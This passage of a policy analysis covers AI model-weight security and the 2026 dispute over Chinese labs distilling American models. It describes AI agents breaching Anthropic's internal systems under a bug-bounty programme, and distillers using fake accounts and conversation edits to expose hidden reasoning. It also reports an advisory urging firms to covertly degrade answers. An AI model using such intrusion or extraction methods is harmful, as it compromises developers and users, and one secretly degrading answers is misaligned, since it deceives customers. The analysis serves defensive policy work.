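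The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it "cannot commit to following" that standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a separate roadmap, Anthropic says it aims for its current models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal their weights, but that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

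Anthropic has a tight schedule for securing its models. It considers it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, they could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, one of the thresholds for which it recommends SL4. Its main programme of security improvements is due by 1 July 2027, and the target is to complete "a strong majority" of them. Anthropic is also working on more ambitious projects, including a mock-up of a secure research environment, but in May 2026 it postponed their first phase to the end of September to speed up the main programme. After early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks, which would cut the weights off from the internet, were feasible within one or two years.

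Google DeepMind ties its security to RAND's levels more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that can automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has described such levels as recommendations for the industry as a whole. Even the highest level in the framework, SL4, is meant to stop only the ordinary operations of leading states, not their top-priority ones.

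The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "High" security for models that reach "High" capability. It lists the kinds of control required, such as restricted access, checks on suppliers and independent audits, but does not use RAND's levels, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI expects to stop a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI had not yet specified the controls for "Critical" models, and it promised to halt further development until it had.

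None of the three promises to withstand the most capable states. Anthropic can be criticised for weakening its promises, but RAND thinks a company that promised SL5 today could not deliver it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems a real danger, since companies already have reasons to spend too little on security.

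### The record of thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light in the following year. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did leak in early 2023, when someone posted the files on a public message board within about a week of Meta sharing them with approved researchers. Because Meta had sent out those copies itself, the leak is little evidence of how well it guarded its own servers.

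The lack of known model thefts is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because a company may not notice that its model was copied and may keep quiet if it does. Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The break-in became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. A state that had stolen weights would have even more reason to keep quiet, since it could go on using them.

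Most known cases involve insiders taking knowledge rather than hackers stealing weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. In October 2026 American authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. Yildirim reports that the FBI is exploring whether he meant to pass information to the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights. A recording device might well capture the know-how that RAND's newer study is about, though it cannot capture weights.

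### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The best-documented recent test of an AI developer's defences became public on 26 October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic it had used AI agents to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded the start-up some months earlier.

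The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales and personnel. They did not attack Claude, Anthropic's model. Cathedral said it had reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Neither company has named the software or the flaws. In its draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every American company.

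Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic records of user accounts. It said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring then flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done, which would break the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires.

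Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the episode looks. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and companies, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He said outside software is a difficulty for every company, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

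Cathedral's list of what it found does not include the weights, and the episode does not show that they were within reach, but it is also poor evidence that they were safe. A tester who follows the rules stops once he has proved his point, but a spy who had got into the personnel system would use it to identify the engineers who handle weights and then target them. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of the agents' activity, but the agents may not have been trying very hard to hide, and a patient intelligence service would try harder. The failure of the direct attack is mildly reassuring, but the attack lasted only days, while RAND's SL4 attacker has a year.

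The 12-hour figure also covers only the successful search, not the days of failure before it. Even on Anthropic's account, though, the result is worrying for the protection of know-how. A company can keep its weights on a few closely watched machines, but its staff have to discuss their work somewhere, and the messages Cathedral reached were about advanced models. OpenAI had a similar warning in September, when another group of ethical hackers found flaws that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

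### What governments contribute to defence

Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral's entry and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Information passed from the government to a company would often be more useful for defense, because an intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service is planning to attack, and how.

Governments give companies general security advice. In April 2024 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, together with allies such as Britain and Australia, published guidance on running AI systems securely, which included storing weights in an isolated vault or a special hardware module. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies lack classified intelligence about the threats they face. Gekker and colleagues list sharing this intelligence among the arrangements that still need to be built.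 Agencies withhold it partly to protect their sources, which is also why prosecutors have struggled to use it in court.

Government testing is more developed, but it mostly concerns what a model can do and how people might misuse it. The American and British governments have institutes that test frontier models, usually by agreement with the developers. Sometimes they also find ordinary security flaws. In 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. This kind of testing protects customers more directly than it protects model weights, because the testers attack the product and not the developer's network.

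Security standards are largely voluntary in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes recommended practices for developing AI software, but companies do not have to follow them. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights but does not set a minimum level of security. The European Union's AI Act is stricter and requires the makers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. A voluntary code that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed asks each developer to specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The European rules do not require companies to keep out the most capable states.

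A government could add most to companies' own protections by vetting their staff, because it can consult police and intelligence files that employers are not allowed to see. The US government investigates people who need clearance for secret government work, but an engineer who handles the weights of a commercial model may never need clearance. His employer then has to rely on references, public records and its own monitoring. Gekker and colleagues list vetting suited to AI developers among the arrangements still missing, along with public money for protections that no single company could justify commercially.

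The American government may also be slow to learn of a theft. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how well the government could detect and respond to theft and other emergencies. They recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and government auditors inside the companies. They also warned that the government might be able to do much less once someone had stolen a powerful model's weights.

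## The 2026 dispute over Chinese copying of American AI models

Even if a company keeps its AI model's weights secure, they can lose part of their value because a rival can learn a great deal from the answers the company sells. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government between them accused eight Chinese companies of copying American models in this way. The dispute was the first large test in AI of an arrangement in which companies defend and governments punish. By early December the American companies had done a lot to defend their models, but the government does not appear to have punished any of the eight for the copying.

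### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer sends it a large set of questions and records the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, so that the student becomes more likely to produce the same answers. For each answer of n words, training tries to reduce

− log P(y₁) − log P(y₂) − … − log P(yₙ)

where P(y₁) is the probability that the student assigns to the first word of the teacher's answer, P(y₂) the probability it assigns to the second word given the question and the first, and so on. (In practice the units are fragments of words, called tokens.) If the student gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of one half, the total is about 69. At 90 percent a word it is about 10.5. Over many thousands of examples the student also becomes better at questions that nobody put to the teacher.

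The most useful material is the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its final answer, because it shows how to reach that answer. The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and the developer then trains the student to earn higher scores. Neither method gives the developer the teacher's weights, so it gets an imitation rather than the original model that someone who stole the weights would have.

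AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI lab uses distillation and that nobody could enforce a ban on it, because any customer can turn the answers they have paid for into training data. Anthropic calls the method legitimate and reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission.

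The disputed campaigns differed from ordinary distillation in how the labs got access and how much they took. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs went through resellers, who opened thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards or credentials stolen from real customers. Using a stolen card is a crime, but breaking a company's terms of service is usually a civil matter, and training a model on Claude's answers may not be unlawful.

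This mixture made the word "theft" contentious. Fortune (2026) described a debate over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, called the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems fraught. American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking, so they are poorly placed to argue that nobody may learn from another's work without consent, though the complaint about false accounts does not depend on that argument.

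### What Anthropic disclosed

On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the labs through network addresses, shared infrastructure and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Google and OpenAI also said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property, according to Lawfare.

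Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, of copying Anthropic's AI. It made the accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that the letter arrived before a hearing on AI. In the letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June.

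In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven labs and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are fairer to compare.

| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
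| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up its own reseller behind a shell company, which offered only American models.

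Publicity did not noticeably discourage the labs. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek had about eighty times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba had reached 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June. If that count was complete, it had at least 122 million more by the end of July, or over two million a day. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because Anthropic could have discovered in August that accounts active in May belonged to Alibaba.

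Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. One request came from a user, probably connected with the Chinese army, who wanted an analysis of camera footage following a single person around Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed material, including live passwords, from someone working with a Russian defence agency's data. Publishing this may have been the harshest punishment any company inflicted in the dispute, because it gave Chinese security officials good reason to drop a supplier that had been sending their files to an American company. There is no public evidence yet that such customers have left.

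These numbers come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute. It competes with the Chinese labs, whose models are much cheaper, and it has long supported American limits on chip exports to China, which it defends in its February disclosure. Outsiders cannot check its counts because only Anthropic has the logs, but its account is detailed enough for the accused companies to contest specific claims.

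### Making the copies worth less

Banning accounts, like seizing TrickBot's servers, caused only a temporary disruption. When Anthropic shut down one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and act against all of them together. It has trained programs called classifiers to recognise the patterns of a copying campaign, and it blocks the requests they flag with confidence. It shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. Users who appear to be reselling access, or working from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, may have to prove their identity.

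Anthropic also made stolen transcripts less useful for training other models by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. With Fable 5.1, it restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Copiers had been using such edits to expose the hidden reasoning.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early results showed 90 to 99 percent less data for distillers to harvest. The safeguards also affected honest customers. Anthropic warned that software which rewrites earlier turns of a conversation, for example to shorten it, might need changes. The classifiers can also block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for some of the requests its safeguards block.

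If the 90 to 99 percent figure holds up, it matters a good deal for deterrence. A thief either gets a model's weights or doesn't, but a distiller gains a little from each exchange, so a defender can reduce V in the attacker's inequality without stopping every request. Suppose that 150 million good exchanges would save a copying lab $300 million in research, and that the accounts and fees would cost it $30 million, for a net gain of $270 million. If safeguards spoil 90 percent of the data and the savings fall in proportion, the lab only breaks even. If they spoil 99 percent, it loses $27 million. Denial could then deter the copying even with no risk of punishment, whereas no AI company can hope to deter a state that wants its weights through denial alone.

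However, the savings may not fall in proportion. Anthropic's research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, so the first few million exchanges may be worth much more than the last. Labs can also buy conversations that resellers have saved, as SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic sees such a buyer's requests only if the buyer also uses Claude directly.

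One company's defences can also send copiers to another company. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, which they thought were less protected. Anthropic had deterred the copying of Fable, but American companies as a group had gained less. Only shared standards, or a penalty that applies no matter which company is copied, would remove the incentive to look for the weakest defence.

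### Washington's threats and the September advisory

The government began its half of the work by deciding to wait. The Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign parties to which American suppliers may not export without a licence, and the licences are hard to get. Stan relays a Reuters report of 17 June that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the administration had not listed them because it was wary of friction with Beijing. Officials had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so a listing would not necessarily have been a penalty for distillation. But DeepSeek was already the best-known of the accused labs, and the government's hesitation over an approved listing is unlikely to deter the others.

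The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July changed the tone of the dispute. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks can show that a model learned from the outputs of American models, but not whether its developer got those outputs through false accounts or from text that people had posted online.

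The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable with a system built to escape detection. Anthropic's September account supports the general charge of copying against Moonshot better than the specific one about Fable. The requests that Anthropic traced to Moonshot's customers went mostly to Claude Opus, a different line of models, and the attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic described was by Zhipu. The government may well have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

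On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns. American prosecutors had made that much stronger charge about the Chinese army's hackers in 2014.

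The agencies' list differs a little from Anthropic's, which includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. The agencies drew on campaigns against several American companies, while Anthropic could see only the campaigns against itself.

All three of the advisory's immediate recommendations were for American AI companies. The agencies advised them to detect suspicious accounts and requests, to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copies less valuable, and to share intelligence with one another. The advisory neither imposed nor announced any penalty on the six firms. It was still useful, because a cloud provider that doubts an American competitor's accusation may take the FBI's more seriously, and only people who can compare several providers' records can see campaigns spread across them.

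The second recommendation carries a risk for ordinary customers. If an AI company openly blocks an innocent customer's request, the customer can complain, but a customer who gets a subtly worse answer may never find out. In June, Anthropic apologised for releasing Fable 5 with invisible restrictions, which it had chosen because they were quicker to build and rarely affected legitimate users (Willison, 2026). It conceded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff". Those restrictions were meant for a different problem, but customers have the same reason to object to secret changes meant for distillers.

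China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". By mid-September it was also threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models.

### Whom the October sanctions punished

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Chinese companies over AI. The sanctions concerned Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who copied his employer's files, and were unrelated to distillation.

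The State Department said that Shanghai Zhisuan Technology knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding founded the company in 2023 and claimed it could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. The department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three targets were linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes two of them as MiraclePlus investment funds.

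The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The department had not used it until February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian company trading as Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The penalties are severe on paper. According to the Treasury's notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the sanctions freeze the funds' property within American reach, bar them from transactions through American banks and forbid Americans to make significant investments in them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports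 that the parties have until 19 January 2027 to wind down some existing business.

Ding received a fairly light sentence. After the jury's verdict, a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison for the remaining offences. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal.

Ding was much easier to punish than Alibaba would be. Prosecutors had a defendant in the United States, thousands of stolen pages and a jury's verdict, and the companies involved were small. Sanctions on one of China's largest companies would also hurt American investors and customers, and would provoke a stronger reaction from Beijing. Even after the October sanctions, the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures". Distillation would also be difficult to fit into a law about trade secrets, because a company that sells its model's answers to the public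 can hardly call them secret. The hidden reasoning is a better candidate, since Anthropic withholds it.

The sanctions may still deter some people. An investor in Beijing, for example, now has a reason to ask a returning engineer where his designs came from. But the labs that use false accounts learned little about their own risk from the sanctions, except that three months after Bessent's threat the government had sanctioned someone else.

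### The November rule and the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November Reuters reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot, after a new Commerce Department rule on computing power took effect on 19 November. American export controls had restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close that route, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for artificial intelligence.)

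Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A lab could do useful experiments with that many, but it could not train a frontier model on them in a reasonable time. Data centres that the operator has linked count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites.

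The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in Chinese hands. American-owned recipients are largely exempt.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the rule could not have forced many existing services to stop by the time Reuters reported the delays. Operators may have turned away new Chinese business immediately or cut back early to be safe, and labs counting on extra capacity may have had to change their plans. But the delays appeared within days of the rule, so they could also have had older causes.

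The rule is better described as denial than as punishment. It covers every company headquartered in China, whether or not it has copied an American model, so neither Z.AI nor Moonshot could escape it by closing its false accounts. A threat can change a company's behaviour only if the change avoids the penalty. The delays therefore don't prove that punishment works, even though the government had accused both companies in September.

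Limits on chips make distillation less useful, because a lab needs computing power to turn millions of answers into a model. Anthropic makes this argument for export controls in its February disclosure. But chip limits also slow a lab's original research, so the chip rule could delay Moonshot even if Moonshot had sent Claude no requests that autumn. Blocking access has a narrower effect, because it deprives the lab of American answers but leaves it free to train on its own data. Judging by Anthropic's October figures, blocking seems to have reduced the supply of those answers considerably before the chip rule existed.

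No one can yet measure the effect of sanctions, since none of the accused labs had been sanctioned for distillation when Reuters published its report. Bessent's threat might have made some of them more cautious, but most of Anthropic's published counts stop by the end of July, days after he spoke. Later counts would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic tightened its defences in the same months. The effect of the 2015 accord on commercial hacking was similarly hard to isolate, although researchers had two years of monthly figures.

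### How much the copying explains

The case for punishing the labs is stronger if their success depends on copying, as the September advisory says it does. The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and says DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million for training a model is misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

Some details in the advisory weaken its case. It says that DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, and GPT-5 may have contributed to those updates, but it could not have contributed to the original R1, which caused such alarm in Washington. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, although OpenAI gave that model away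 for anyone to download and build on.

Fedasiuk thinks copying explains less of China's progress in AI than many people in Washington would like to believe. He accepts that it helps Chinese labs get a model started on reasoning. But he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he credits Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents to Moonshot itself. He thinks ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. China's Commerce Ministry went further in October, saying the country's achievements in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

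Just Security gives some reasons to think that copying matters. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, although the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get so close with much less computing power. Efficient engineering could also explain it, and so could the advantage of following another lab, since knowing that a method works means wasting less time on those that don't.

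The best evidence would come from training the same student model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Anthropic says its own experiments found a significant improvement, but it did not give the size in its September account. The Chinese labs could settle much of the argument by publishing what they trained on, but they are unlikely to. Fedasiuk's middle position seems right on the public evidence. A lab would be unlikely to run 1.6 million exchanges a day through false accounts if they were useless, and a lab that could only copy would not produce methods that its rivals adopt.

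Anthropic has another concern, which does not depend on who is ahead. It found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. This is a serious concern for models that anyone can download, but it applies equally to a model that a Chinese lab develops honestly and releases without safeguards.

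### Punishing fraud or punishing distillation

Fedasiuk proposes sanctioning Chinese labs for industrial-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself. He believes the government already has the legal powers it needs. A general ban on distillation would protect two or three frontier labs but hurt every other developer, including American ones. American businesses also depend on the Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that they should "absolutely" use the ones that are cheaper than their American competitors. Sanctions on a lab could make it legally risky for those businesses to pay for its services, but could not remove copies of its models that have already been downloaded.

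Punishing fraud also has practical advantages. Investigators can prove it from payment records and account data without having to show what went into a model's training. A lab can also avoid the penalty by stopping, so the threat may deter it. But a lab can buy transcripts from a reseller who uses the false accounts, and a penalty limited to those who commit the fraud would encourage more labs to do this, as SenseTime did. The penalty would also need to cover companies that knowingly buy transcripts obtained by fraud, as Executive Order 13694 has done for stolen trade secrets since 2015.

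H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, was introduced in the House on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities were extracting the capabilities of closed American models. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", making them eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions that freeze their property. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031.

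The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (2026). It had apparently gone no further by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it and put the accused labs on the Entity List. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

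Critics of the bill want to draw the line close to where Fedasiuk does. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) summarises their objections. They object that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breach of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. An American AI company could in effect widen the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, because the government might otherwise rely on accusations from the companies' American competitors.

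The demand for evidence is reasonable, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the government could often meet it. But the bill would allow sanctions without requiring them. The administration could already have put DeepSeek on the Entity List in 2025, when its own committee approved the listing. With a new list of attackers, the same officials would still have to weigh sanctions against friction with Beijing.

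A second bill, with sponsors from both parties, would put more government effort into denial. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance for companies and bring the industry together on cyber defence. These measures could help against copiers who move from a well-protected model to a weaker one, as Zhipu did, and would not require the US government to risk a quarrel with China.

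## Attacks on AI that the present division leaves uncovered

Anthropic could make its answers less useful to copiers while the copying was still going on. A developer whose weights are stolen can't respond this way, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Employees can also leave with a company's know-how, and a hostile army can destroy its buildings.

### Theft of weights by a foreign state

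In this case, denial is mostly the developer's job, and none of the leading American developers promises to keep out the most capable states. Only the government can punish the thief, and the August 2026 programme does not help it do so because it excludes foreign intelligence services.

Punishment is also unusually weak against this kind of theft. Wasil and colleagues imagine an American developer that pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an employee's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The American government then has few options, because it cannot take the weights back and may need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy.

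They therefore want the government to act mainly before a theft. If intelligence agencies learned that a state was planning one, the government could lock down the data centre that held the weights, negotiate with the suspected state, or disrupt its hackers before they struck. These options all depend on the agencies discovering the plan in time, which they may not do.

The threat of punishment can still deter a state from stealing a model, but after the theft, sanctions can do little except discourage the next one. A government cannot check that a spy agency has deleted every copy of the model, so it cannot make deletion a condition for lifting sanctions. The thief therefore has little reason to stop using the model.

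A stolen model loses value as better ones appear. A government can reduce its value further only by limiting the computing power available to the thief. The US Commerce Department already restricts exports for a similar reason. CyberScoop reported that the department imposed licence requirements on Chinese organisations, partly to keep the Chinese government from getting very powerful computers for military AI.

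Such limits work better against some uses than others. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips, or 16 if they come in the usual servers of eight. The November rule on computing power applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre just below that threshold could run 47 copies of the stolen model, and each copy could handle many requests at once. That would be plenty for a team of hackers, but far too little for a state that wanted the model to do the work of a large research industry, or wanted to train a successor.

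Export limits also do not take away the chips the thief already has. China has enough chips to make considerable use of a stolen model even if it never imported any more.

### Copying by a foreign company

Companies have done most of the work against distillation so far. The August 2026 programme may give the government a new way to respond, because it targets foreign groups that are not part of a government. But suppose a Chinese lab copies an American model through false accounts, and the Chinese government knows about it. American officials could approve an attack on the lab's computers only if they read the programme's definition of a target as covering such a lab.

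The lab could be a target even if the Chinese government knew what it was doing, because the memorandum also covers groups with state support. It would be harder to show that the lab had committed a "cyber-enabled crime", since a reseller may have used the stolen cards without telling it. Officials could treat the false accounts as fraud, but they would also have to call the lab a transnational criminal organisation, the memorandum's term for its targets. That term would not easily fit Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York.

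Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) ask in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* whether the legal powers behind the programme apply outside an ordinary criminal investigation. This matters because American prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of the accused labs. Officials could perhaps stretch the definition to cover a copying lab, but its drafters plainly wrote it for gangs.

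An attack would probably achieve little. It might wipe the answers the accused lab had collected, but the lab could have backups and may already have trained a model on those answers. Several of the accused labs publish their models for anyone to download, so no operation could remove every copy. The American developer might also be paying for the attack, since participating companies can make commercial agreements with other businesses. One AI company would then be funding an attack on a competitor with the US government's approval, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to regard that as law enforcement.

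Sanctions are a better fit because the government does not have to decide how independent a company is of the state. Under Executive Order 13694, the US Treasury has sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that employed several hackers backed by the Chinese state. The Treasury acted because of the company's ties to its majority owner, Zhou Shuai, whose property it had also blocked, so it did not matter whether Heiying was a private business or an arm of the state.

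If Fedasiuk is right that the government already has enough power to punish account fraud, the gap in this case exists because the government is reluctant to use that power. A lab that buys old transcripts from a reseller is harder to punish, because it can say it didn't know about any fraud.

### Theft by an insider

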